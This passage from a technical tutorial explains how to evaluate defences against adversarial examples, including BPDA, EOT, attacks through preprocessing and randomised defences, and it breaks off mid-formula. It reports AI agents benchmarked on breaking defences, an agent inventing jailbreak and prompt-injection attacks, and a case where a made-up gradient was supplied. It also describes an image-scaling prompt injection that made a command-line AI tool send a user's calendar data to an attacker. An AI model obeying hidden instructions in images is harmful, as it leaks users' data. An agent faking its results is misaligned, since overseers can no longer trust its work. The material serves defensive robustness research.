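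The tester should also check that the attack ran for enough iterations. If doubling them raises the success rate, it did not. At a perturbation bound of 8/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet generally need no more than 1,000 iterations, though Carlini and colleagues cite a case that needed a million. Passing this check shows only that the attack has stopped improving, and PGD with a fixed step size may stop improving early, with a poor result.

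Some of this checking can be automated. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) propose six measurements that software can take while a gradient attack runs, and a fix for each kind of failure. They tried these on more than 15 models in three application domains.

Carlini and colleagues included most of these signs in their 2019 checklist, but they warn that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A worthless defence could satisfy every item, while Madry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences then known, didn't satisfy them all. They chose each item because it would have exposed the flaw in several evaluations that later proved wrong, and they expected the common mistakes to change. Any of these signs is therefore a good reason to distrust an evaluation, though finding none is only weak evidence that a defence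 works.

### Planting an adversarial example

The tester can get stronger evidence by running the attack on a model that is certain to be vulnerable. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a way to build one from the defended model itself. They call it a unit test, after the small checks that programmers write for pieces of code. For each test image x and budget ε, the tester takes these steps:

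1. Keep every layer of the network except the last. These layers turn an image into a list of features, and they contain whatever might obstruct the attack.
2. Draw random "inner" images well within the budget, say less than ε/2 from x, and random "boundary" images at a distance of exactly ε.
3. Train a new last layer to put x and the inner images in class 0 and the boundary images in class 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this x. Otherwise, scale its outputs to the same range as the original model's.
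4. Run the attack from the original evaluation on the rebuilt model, starting at x. Every boundary image is an adversarial example, so the attack has something to find.
5. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries, and record whether any of them succeeds.

An attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. Step 5 is a control that checks whether random guessing scores nearly as well as the attack, in which case the test is too easy to be informative. They advise starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. If it never does, the attack has failed.

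Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. One of these was for a defence by Sarkar and colleagues that nobody had broken before. The original attack scored 0.04, missing the planted example 96% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the evaluation code let batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network, update its statistics during the attack, so the model changed while the attack ran. Once they froze those statistics and raised the PGD steps from 20 to 75, the score rose to 1.0 and the defence's robust accuracy dropped from 60.15% to 1% or less.

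Two flawed evaluations passed the unit test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the image's true label. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The unit test can't catch this error because the rebuilt model always labels the starting image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. The test also assumes that the defence ends in a linear layer, and other designs need their own version of it.

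Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also failed the unit test. The defences are still broken, because an adversarial example is valid even if the attack that found it was weak. A failed test counts against a claim of robustness, however, because that claim depends on the attack being good enough to find any adversarial examples that exist.

### One line of code at IEEE S&P 2024

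In 2024 the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main computer security conferences, accepted a paper whose own results contained several of these warning signs. The paper presented Sabre, a preprocessing step in front of an adversarially trained classifier, and reported that Sabre cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 29% to 11%.

Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points out that the defence paper reported more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, although by the grey-image argument accuracy can't exceed 10%. Accuracy on a set of spoken commands was about 84% without an attack and up to 96% under one. The authors replied that their preprocessing removes noise and so improves accuracy. Carlini answers that, in that case, returning the input unchanged would have been a stronger attack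 than the ones they used.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) gives the technical account. In the defence paper it examines, PGD with 100 iterations did worse than a single step of FGSM, and there was no adaptive attack. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and screenshots of the defence paper, and it identified both the impossible accuracy and the improvement under attack. The reviewers had missed these problems, though GPT-4 was shown the relevant figures.

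The cause was a misuse of BPDA, a technique for getting round gradient masking. Sabre's preprocessing already had a useful gradient, but the evaluation code replaced it with BPDA's cruder approximation, which caused gradient masking. When Carlini changed the one line that applied BPDA, accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.3 fell below 5%, then to 0% with 100 iterations instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 also fell to 0%.

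Three more versions of Sabre followed, and Carlini broke each with another tiny edit, although the attack on the second version succeeded only 21% of the time on MNIST. The second version added a rounding function whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. The third rounded values inside the defence to eight levels, which made the gradient zero and gave an apparent accuracy of 90% on CIFAR-10. Carlini left out the rounding while making the examples and restored it for the final test, and accuracy fell to 0%. Against the fourth version, PGD raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini put a minus sign in front of the step size, and accuracy dropped to 4%.

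The same conference had also accepted a paper in 2023 that reported an attack success rate of about 30% at a budget of 2.5, although pixel values only run from 0 to 1.

### Attacks that cheat and tests that are too small

Bugs can also make a defence look weaker than it is. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) corrects an earlier version of the report, in which the attack made changes ten times larger than the budget allowed. The attack ran in stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of the original image. For the corrected version, one script saves the finished examples to disk and a separate script tests them against the original defence and data. Any red team could do the same with little effort.

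The corrected attack left the defence about 11% accurate on CIFAR-10, using 100 test images. (The original evaluation's pass rate on the unit test had been only 60%.) With so few images, chance matters. If a tester draws n images at random and measures an accuracy of p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.11 × 0.89/100) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues attach a margin of about 2.5 points to their figure, but that is the spread over ten runs of a randomised defence. It covers the choice of images only if each run uses new ones.

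Their conclusion still holds, because the standard attack had left 62% accuracy and chance can't explain a gap of 50 points. Chance could explain a smaller gap. The standard error is largest near 50% accuracy, where it is 5 points for 100 images, so if one defence scores 48% and another 55%, each on its own 100 images, the tester can't tell which is better. At 11% accuracy, the error falls to 1 point with 1,000 images and to about 0.3 with all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

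Sampling error can make the measured accuracy too high or too low, but a weak attack can only make it too high. Testing on more images reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for a weak attack.

### What AI agents can break unaided

Checking an evaluation this carefully takes expert time, much of it spent getting other people's code to run. Athalye and colleagues took five times as long to rebuild the ICLR defences as to attack them. AI agents might take over some of this work, although Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all 13 of the defences they studied.

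*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents based on language models can break defences against adversarial examples. Each agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may alter each image, and must return altered images that fool the defence. It succeeds if accuracy falls below half its original level. Together, the agents broke 37% of the real defences but 87% of a second set, which experts had rewritten as clear teaching exercises. The best single model on the real defences, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of them, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%. On the exercises the two models scored 79% and 75%, so success on the exercises is a poor guide to success on real defences.

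The preprint of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on where agents got stuck. The researchers began with almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years and ended with 51 working implementations from 46 papers. Most of the code they tried wouldn't run even after hours of work. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the best model on real defences in that version, got 31 of the 51 into a form it could attack and obtained gradients for 22. FGSM worked on 13 and an iterative attack on 11. In one case the agent supplied a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the pixel values. When following the gradient didn't lead to adversarial examples, the agent never found the right fix. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for TensorFlow 1, an older version of the machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that it doesn't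 have.

All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at long programming tasks, so 37% is best treated as a lower bound. *Claudini* (2026) studies language models instead of image classifiers, and in it an agent running on Claude devised new white-box attacks. These beat all of the 30+ existing methods tested on jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the model reads). Claude mostly recombined ideas from those methods, which is also how Tramèr and colleagues broke their 13 defences. Their claim still seems right for a fixed attack like AutoAttack, but it no longer holds for an agent that can read the defence's code and rewrite its attack.

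A red team can easily check an agent's success by running the saved images through the defence. An agent's failure is much weaker evidence that the defence is robust. Sonnet 3.7 failed to break 40 real defences, but it never got 20 of those into a form it could attack.

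## Fixed preprocessing: compression, quantisation and smoothing

Sabre's preprocessing had a usable gradient, but the evaluation code discarded it. Many common transformations have no usable gradient because they round values, and this rounding also removes the perturbation. BPDA is the right tool against these transformations. This section mainly covers fixed transformations, which always give the same output for the same input.

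### What the transformations do to a perturbation

Bit-depth reduction leaves fewer possible values for each pixel. At 3 bits there are eight, about 36 steps apart on the scale from 0 to 255. A pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 becomes 109, 73 and 182. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can move green anywhere from 56 to 72 and it still rounds to 73. But raising blue by one step, to 201, changes its rounded value from 182 to 219. Rounding therefore removes most small changes and greatly enlarges the few that cross a threshold. An attack designed without accounting for the rounding crosses thresholds only by chance.

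JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of patterns instead of pixel values. It cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine chequerboard. It divides the strength of each pattern by a set number and rounds the result, and the decoder multiplies it back. If the divisor is 20, a strength of 47 becomes 2.35, rounds to 2 and comes back as 40. A perturbation that raises the strength to 49 has no effect, but one that raises it to 51 changes the output to 60. Lower quality settings use larger divisors, and fine patterns generally get larger divisors than coarse ones.

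Smoothing replaces each pixel with the average or median of its neighbourhood. A perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8 from pixel to pixel mostly cancels out in the average, but one that adds 8 to every pixel in a patch of sky survives. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again has a similar effect.

Compression, quantisation or smoothing often stops a stored adversarial example from working, because the example depends on a precise pattern of small changes and may lie only just across a class boundary. How often this happens varies a lot. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, tested six kinds of preprocessing on 500 images that three ImageNet classifiers had all labelled correctly. They ran one-step FGSM on each classifier without preprocessing, then preprocessed the adversarial images,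 so this is a static test with a weak attack.

The best result was on ResNet50, where reducing images to 4 bits restored the correct label for 52% of the examples that had fooled the model. On MobileNetV2, a smaller network for phones and cameras, blurring followed by JPEG compression worked best, at 26%. Both figures are for a perturbation budget of 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about an eighth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. At larger budgets, recovery on MobileNetV2 stayed below 9%, low enough to reject the defence in those cases without an adaptive test.

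On the third network, EfficientNetB0, no setting restored more than 0.6%, but that figure is hard to trust because the measured image quality of the examples was identical at every budget. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal input scaling, but feeding the network altered images on the wrong pixel scale could produce the same pattern. The results on unaltered images are easier to believe because they involve no attack. Reducing those images to 4 bits cut EfficientNetB0's accuracy from 100% to 57%, and JPEG at quality 90 cut it to 91%.

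### Attacking through a step that has no gradient

Let g be the preprocessing step and f the classifier, so that the defended model is f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient an attacker needs is

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x).

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g, which shows how each output value changes with each input value. If g rounds its input, J(x) is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product, even though the second factor, the classifier's own gradient, is still usable.

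A preprocessing step has to keep the picture recognisable, so g(x) is close to x. If the two were exactly equal, J(x) would be the identity matrix. Athalye and colleagues therefore put the identity matrix in its place:

∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), evaluated at u = g(x).

To use this, the attacker runs the real preprocessing, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image and applies that gradient to the unprocessed one. The PGD step becomes

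xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇ᵤL(f(u), y))), with u = g(xₖ).

BPDA can treat the derivative of a rounding function as 1, even though the true derivative is 0, because the rounded value rises as fast as the input over a wide enough range. Suppose the defence rounds to the nearest tenth, and the classifier's gradient points towards a higher value for a pixel at 0.33. A first step of 0.01 takes the pixel to 0.34, which still rounds to 0.3. The attack continues from 0.34, and by the third step the pixel is at 0.36, which rounds to 0.4. Individual steps can be wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary gradient attack.

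The general form works for any part h of a model that lacks a useful derivative. The attacker chooses a smooth function s with s(x) ≈ h(x), runs h on the forward pass and differentiates s on the backward pass. The identity is the special case s(x) = x.

If the attacker also used s on the forward pass, the gradients would come from a different model and be computed at points the real model never reaches. Athalye and colleagues found that using s on both passes failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. But it is sometimes enough, as when Carlini left the rounding out of Sabre's third version.

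The choice of s can matter a great deal. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found this in *Keep It Real* when they attacked JPEG compression in front of a ResNet50, using ten steps of PGD on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| How the attack handles JPEG | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 70.3 |
| Ignores it | 65.7 |
| BPDA with the identity | 18.7 |
| Gradient of a differentiable version of JPEG | 8.7 |
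| BPDA with a network trained to imitate JPEG | 5.2 |

With 400 steps instead of ten, the attack using the differentiable version reduced accuracy to 0.26% on a sample of 5,000 images. The measured accuracy of the same defended classifier is therefore 66% or 0.3%, depending on the attack. Even a tester who knows about BPDA would report 18.7% if they tried only the identity approximation for ten steps.

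BPDA can also help when the preprocessing is differentiable. Räber and colleagues tested Hyperprior, a neural network that compresses images, and found that PGD using Hyperprior's exact gradient had no effect. Replacing that gradient with random noise made no difference, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. When they trained another network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network for the backward pass, accuracy fell from 79% to 1%.

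Compression held up better when the model filled in plausible detail, such as leaf texture, where it had discarded the original. One such model, CRDR, has an adjustable level of realism. Under 400 steps of PGD at 4/255, it kept 19.2% accuracy at high realism and 7.7% at low realism. Doubling the steps from 200 had lowered the high-realism figure by less than a point, so the attack had nearly stopped improving. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism provides genuine robustness. Part of the gap comes from clean accuracy, which was 62% at high realism and 46% at low, but the share of correct answers that survived was also higher, at 31% against 17%. At 8/255, the high-realism version kept only 6.5% accuracy.

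### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding shows how to choose a stand-in when the identity won't do. It replaces each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, with a list of l zeros and ones:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise, for k = 1, …, l.

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a list of binary digits. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues proposed the defence to break up the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Because the output has a different shape from the input, the attacker can't substitute the identity function for the encoding when computing gradients.

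Athalye and colleagues used this stand-in:

τ̂(x)ₖ = min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

For 0.66 it gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. Rounding every entry up gives the real encoding. (The paper says to round down, which would turn every entry here into zero and must be a slip.) Each entry above zero has a derivative of 1 with respect to x and the others have a derivative of 0, so the gradient for this pixel is the sum of the classifier's gradients with respect to the first six entries. This was good enough for the attack, though it is only approximate, because raising the pixel past 0.7 would switch on the seventh entry, which contributes nothing to the sum.

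Buckman and colleagues reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the encoding alone, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), and 80% with adversarial training added. Both numbers came from a white-box attack they had designed for the encoded inputs. They also found that examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model lowered accuracy from 80% to 67%, which suggested that the white-box attack was too weak.

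BPDA reduced accuracy with the encoding alone to 1% at half that budget and 0% at the full budget. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Madry's adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% in the same study, so adding the encoding seems to have made the model less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the model had trained against the weaker attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

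### Guo's five transformations

Much of the interest in preprocessing goes back to *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017), which tested five transformations on ImageNet. Its "gray-box" attacker had the network's parameters but didn't know that a transformation was in use, so the tests were not adaptive. In this setting, averaging predictions over 30 random crops classified 40–60% of attacked images correctly, when the most that could be expected was 76%. Two more elaborate transformations, described in the table below, reached 30–40%. Training the network on transformed images improved results, though JPEG and bit-depth reduction remained weak against an attacker who had the retrained network.

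Guo and colleagues considered attackers who know the defence. They dismissed median filtering because an attacker can compute gradients through it, and argued that a strong transformation should be random and have no derivative. That was a reasonable argument in 2017, but attackers can get round a missing derivative with BPDA and randomness with EOT.

Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the original results, in which the strongest defences kept over 60% accuracy against changes whose Euclidean length was 1% of the image's. They then attacked each transformation with a method suited to it.

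| Transformation | What it does | Technique needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | Averages predictions over random crops | EOT |
| Bit-depth reduction | Keeps 3 bits per value | BPDA with the identity |
| JPEG compression | Compresses at quality 75 | BPDA with the identity |
| Total variance minimisation | Drops about half the pixels at random and rebuilds a smooth image from the rest | BPDA and EOT |
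| Image quilting | Rebuilds the image from small patches of clean photographs | BPDA and EOT |

At the same budget, the attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0%. It also reached its randomly chosen target class every time, which is harder than causing an arbitrary mistake. The defence's developers replied that quilting might hold up better if the attacker did not fully know how it worked.

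### When the attacker doesn't know the preprocessing

That reply describes a common situation, since an outsider attacking a commercial system rarely knows how it prepares its inputs. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied attackers who see only the final label. They found that one ordinary preprocessing step in front of an ImageNet classifier could make such attacks need changes up to seven times larger, and that running the attacks for longer didn't close the gap.

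Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels a side keeps 50,176 of 1,048,576 pixels, or under 5%, and ignores the rest. An attack that spreads its change evenly over the large image therefore wastes most of it on discarded pixels, and needs an ℓ2 change √(1,048,576/50,176) ≈ 4.6 times as large to have the same effect on the pixels that are kept. This matches the measurements almost exactly. HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, needed an average change of 3.6 on the bare classifier and 16.5 with resizing in front.

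An attacker who knows the resizing method can avoid the waste. They shrink the image themselves, attack the small version and then look for the smallest change to the large image that shrinks to the same result. Resizing is linear, so it amounts to multiplying the image by a matrix M, and the answer has an exact formula:

δ = M⁺(x′ₘ − xₘ),

where xₘ is the small image, x′ₘ its adversarial version and M⁺ the pseudo-inverse of M. This brought the average change down to 3.7, almost as low as with no preprocessing.

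The shortcut doesn't work for JPEG or bit-depth reduction, whose outputs can take only certain values. Sitawarin and colleagues instead preprocess every query before sending it, so that the attack explores only directions that survive the rounding. Against JPEG at quality 60, this cut the average change from 9.2 to 1.5. That is less than the 3.6 for the classifier without preprocessing, presumably because compression had already moved some images closer to a class boundary. The reduction was proportionally smaller against Hyperprior, a learned compression method, where the average fell from 25.1 to 15.8.

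An attacker can also learn the preprocessing with few queries. The attacker first finds two images that differ by one step in one pixel but receive different labels, which takes about 40 queries. Almost any further change to these images will give both the same label. The attacker then guesses a preprocessing step, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels, and alters both images in ways that this step would remove completely. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before and the labels stay different; otherwise, at least one label will probably change.

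Sitawarin and colleagues tried to identify the preprocessing used by models hosted on Hugging Face, a public model repository. On average, they needed 52 queries to identify a crop, 70 for a JPEG quality setting, 49 for a common resizing method and 632 when they allowed for any size from 200 to 800 pixels. An attacker only has to do this once before attacking any number of images, so keeping the preprocessing secret offers little protection in a system that answers queries.

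An attacker who can't query the system can prepare for several possible kinds of preprocessing at once. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested this on photographs altered to stop a face recognition system from matching them to the person shown. Such a system detects the face, crops and resizes it, and compares its features with those of known faces. The researchers gave the attacker the recognition model and varied only the preprocessing, using seven face detectors and four resizing methods. They ran three attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 people.

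With matching detectors, the attacks almost always succeeded. With different detectors, the success rate depended heavily on the pair and fell as low as 22%. The resizing method made little difference, except that an attack called MIM barely worked when prepared with nearest-neighbour resizing. This happened even against a system that used the same resizing method, which suggests that the attack was faulty rather than that the system was robust.

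To cope with an unknown detector, Croft and colleagues averaged the attack's loss over nine preprocessing functions Aᵢ:

L(x′) = (1/9) · Σ L(x′, Aᵢ).

Five of the functions cropped the face with different detectors, and four resized the image with randomly chosen methods. The averaging is the same as in EOT, except that here the attacker is uncertain about a fixed system. The largest increase in success rate was from 66% to 90%, for an attack prepared with one detector (MTCNN) and tested against another (OpenCV). The attack became somewhat weaker against its original detector, but not enough to lower its success rate. These gains may be overestimates, because the attacker drew detectors from the same software library as the target systems and so could have included the target's detector.

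The study also found that the perturbation slightly moves the region the detector picks out as a face, which complicates white-box tests. For LowKey, another of the three attacks, this shift raised the average similarity between the original and altered faces from −0.58 to −0.30 (lower is better for the attacker). Croft and colleagues kept the original crop in their main tests, so the attacks would probably succeed a little less often against the full system.

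### When the resizing is the weakness

An attacker who doesn't know about the resizing wastes effort on pixels it discards, but one who knows which pixels it keeps can exploit it. If nearest-neighbour resizing keeps fewer than 5% of the pixels, the attacker can change only those to match a different picture. A person looking at the full-size image sees the original with some faint speckle, while the model receives the other picture. According to *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), Xiao and colleagues discovered this attack in 2017.

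In such an attack, the classifier correctly labels the picture it receives, so improving the classifier won't help. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Preprocessing* that the attack therefore works on any model. A standard test at 8/255 is also likely to miss it, because the attacker changes few pixels but may change them a lot.

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) traces these attacks to scaling algorithms that don't treat all pixels equally. One remedy is area scaling, which averages all the pixels in each region so that no small subset controls the result. Quiring and colleagues developed another defence and tested it against both adaptive attackers and attackers unaware of it.

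Scaling defences also need to block small adversarial changes, not just the substitution of a whole new image. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) introduced a black-box attack that jointly targets the scaling step, any defence around it and the classifier. Most existing scaling defences were ineffective against it. An attacker who can also exploit the classifier needs only a small change to survive the resizing, which is much easier than getting a whole new image through.

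The problem persists in systems built on language models. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), researchers at the security company Trail of Bits hid written instructions that became legible only after a system shrank the image. Google's Gemini command-line tool followed the instructions and sent a user's calendar data to the attacker, partly because a setting approved tool use without asking the user. The same approach worked on Google Assistant and several other products. The researchers identified each system's scaling method by sending it test images such as chequerboards and concentric circles.

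Trail of Bits advises developers to limit upload dimensions instead of shrinking images, and to show users exactly what the model receives if shrinking is unavoidable. It places even more importance on requiring confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action.

### The case for cheap preprocessing

Fixed preprocessing stops many attackers who don't adapt to it, a group that includes anyone replaying examples from a public collection. An uninformed PGD attacker lost nearly all their success against the JPEG step that Räber and colleagues eventually broke, and Mukta and colleagues measured the step's running time at under a millisecond per image.

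Compression may also reduce the success of some attackers who know about it. *DRIFT* (2026) attacked robot-control models with an adversarial patch, an image region that the attacker can change freely. JPEG at quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%. Including JPEG in the PGD loop raised the rate only to 28.7%, still far below the rate with no defence. This would be a real benefit if it held up against stronger attacks, but the evidence comes from one adaptive attack, and the ImageNet results show how much more JPEG's protection can weaken when the attack uses a better stand-in for JPEG and more steps.

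*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports less encouraging results for AI agents that read web-shop pages. With JPEG compression at quality 60, the agent was 40% accurate on attacked pages when the attacker didn't know about the compression, but only 8.3% accurate when the attacker used BPDA. The compression lowered accuracy on clean pages by only 3 points. The sample was only 60 pages, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two attacks, roughly 28–52% and 2–17%, don't overlap.

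## Randomised preprocessing and diffusion purification

With fixed preprocessing, an attacker who knows the method can work out exactly what the classifier will receive. Many developers therefore randomise the preprocessing, so that even someone with all the code can't predict how a particular input will be changed. Randomness also makes a defence harder to test, because the same image may get the right label on one attempt and the wrong one on the next.

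### Averaging the gradient over many draws

Suppose the defence draws a transformation t at random from a distribution T and classifies t(x). The loss now varies from draw to draw, so the attacker tries to raise its average:

J(x) = E[L(f(t(x)), y)], averaging over t.

If T contains transformations t₁, …, tₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, this average is Σ pᵢL(f(tᵢ(x)), y). The probabilities don't depend on x, so the attacker can differentiate term by term:

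∇J(x) = Σ pᵢ∇L(f(tᵢ(x)), y) = E[∇L(f(t(x)), y)].

The gradient of the average is therefore the average of the gradients. This also holds for continuous distributions under mild smoothness conditions. When there are too many transformations to list, the attacker draws m of them at each step and estimates the gradient as (1/m) · Σ ∇L(f(tⱼ(x)), y), with a random error that shrinks as 1/√m. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). If a transformation has no usable gradient, the attacker applies BPDA within each draw.

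Some attackers average the model's outputs over random draws before computing the loss. Liu and Wei (2025) point out in *How Do Diffusion Models Improve Adversarial Robustness?* that, under cross-entropy, this objective differs from the average loss. If the correct class gets a probability of 0.9 on one draw and 0.1 on another, the average loss is 1.20, but the loss of the average probability is 0.69.

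Athalye and colleagues used EOT against a defence by Xie and colleagues that resizes and pads images at random. The defence enlarges an image of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330 and places it at a random position in a black frame of 331 by 331, which gives 12,528 possible outcomes. Xie and colleagues had tested an attack on a small, fixed set of these outcomes, and the model still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. They called an attack over many more outcomes "computationally impossible".

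The attack in the defence's original evaluation had overfitted to a fixed set of random transformations. Expectation over transformation (EOT) avoids this by sampling new transformations at every step, and it reduced accuracy to 0.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues counted an image as broken only if the model misclassified it ten times out of ten. This rule favours the defence, because an image misclassified on 80% of draws would still count as unbroken about nine times in ten.

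### Many random defences fall without EOT

EOT became the standard tool against randomness, but it may not be why most of these defences broke. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) reran published attacks on five randomised defences with only one draw per step, changing nothing else but the number and size of the steps.

| Defence | Steps × draws with EOT | Success (%) | Steps with one draw each | Success (%) |
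|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 1,000 | 99.0 |
| Xie | 1,000 × 30 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Dhillon | 500 × 10 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Xiao | 100 × 1,000 | 100 | 40,000 | 98.4 |
| Roth | 100 × 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 96.1 |

Each step of an ordinary attack uses a new random draw, so the errors average out if the steps are small enough. EOT helps when the draws differ more. Gao and colleagues compared two targeted attacks against Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, each using 1,000 gradient computations. EOT with 100 steps of ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of images, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps of one draw each.

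A developer might respond by adding more randomness, but this makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. Developers usually correct this by training the classifier on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defence. If the classifier f gives the same answer whichever transformation t is drawn, so that f(t(x)) = f(x), the attacker can ignore the transformation.

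They prove this for a simple case in which each input is a single number. The two classes are equally common, with inputs centred on −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1, which pushes inputs towards the positive class. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold to compensate, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining noise. The table shows the results of their formulas for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a budget of 0.5.

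| Stage | Clean accuracy (%) | Correct answers that survive attack (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Noise, original classifier | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Noise, retrained classifier | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, where the defence seems to help until retraining and voting remove the benefit. In the last column, which counts all inputs, the noise never improves robust accuracy. It only makes the classifier wrong more often before any attack, which leaves fewer correct answers, and ones that are harder to overturn. This fits their view that the apparent robustness comes from introducing errors.

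They found the same trade-off on photographs, with a defence that applies up to six random transformations in a row. Fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90% but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

Randomness hinders black-box attackers limited to a few queries by confusing their searches. In a plain-language summary, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, Gao and colleagues report finding no evidence that randomness works against white-box attackers. They make an exception for randomised smoothing, which can still certify robustness.

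### BaRT and noisy gradients

The defence in that last experiment was a reduced version of BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), which Raff and colleagues proposed in 2019. The full version applies several of more than 20 transformations in random order with random settings. Raff and colleagues tested it against PGD with EOT and BPDA, training neural networks to imitate the transformations that had no gradient. They reported 36% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 1.5% for an adversarially trained model.

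Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT for a ten-class subset of ImageNet and found that the imitation networks had weakened the attack. With all the transformations, accuracy was 52% under BPDA with these networks and 36% when the attack treated every transformation as the identity. As a check, they repeated the test with only the differentiable transformations, for which they could compute exact gradients. Accuracy was then 26% with exact gradients, 41% with the identity and 65% with the imitation networks. Although a trained imitation was the best stand-in for JPEG compression in Räber and colleagues' tests, these results show that a tester can't assume the more elaborate stand-in is better.

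Even exact gradients varied a lot between draws of the random transformations, and attacks succeeded more often when their gradient estimates varied less. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and a loss that is linear in the logits. They recommend at least a few thousand steps. A carefully tuned, differentiable version of BaRT had a clean accuracy of 89% on Imagenette, another ten-class subset of ImageNet. AutoAttack with EOT reduced this only to 85%, PGD with EOT to 70%, and Sitawarin and colleagues' attack to 6%.

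### Trying the same image again

Some attackers need an adversarial example to work only once. Someone trying to get one spam message through a filter can keep submitting it until the filter's randomness works in their favour. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), after children who repeat a request until a parent gives in.

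If the model misclassifies an image with probability q on each independent draw, the chance of at least one failure in N draws is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

With q = 0.2 and N = 10, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. But if the defence takes a majority vote over ten draws, at least six must fail, and the probability of that is

Σ C(10, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summing over k from 6 to 10,

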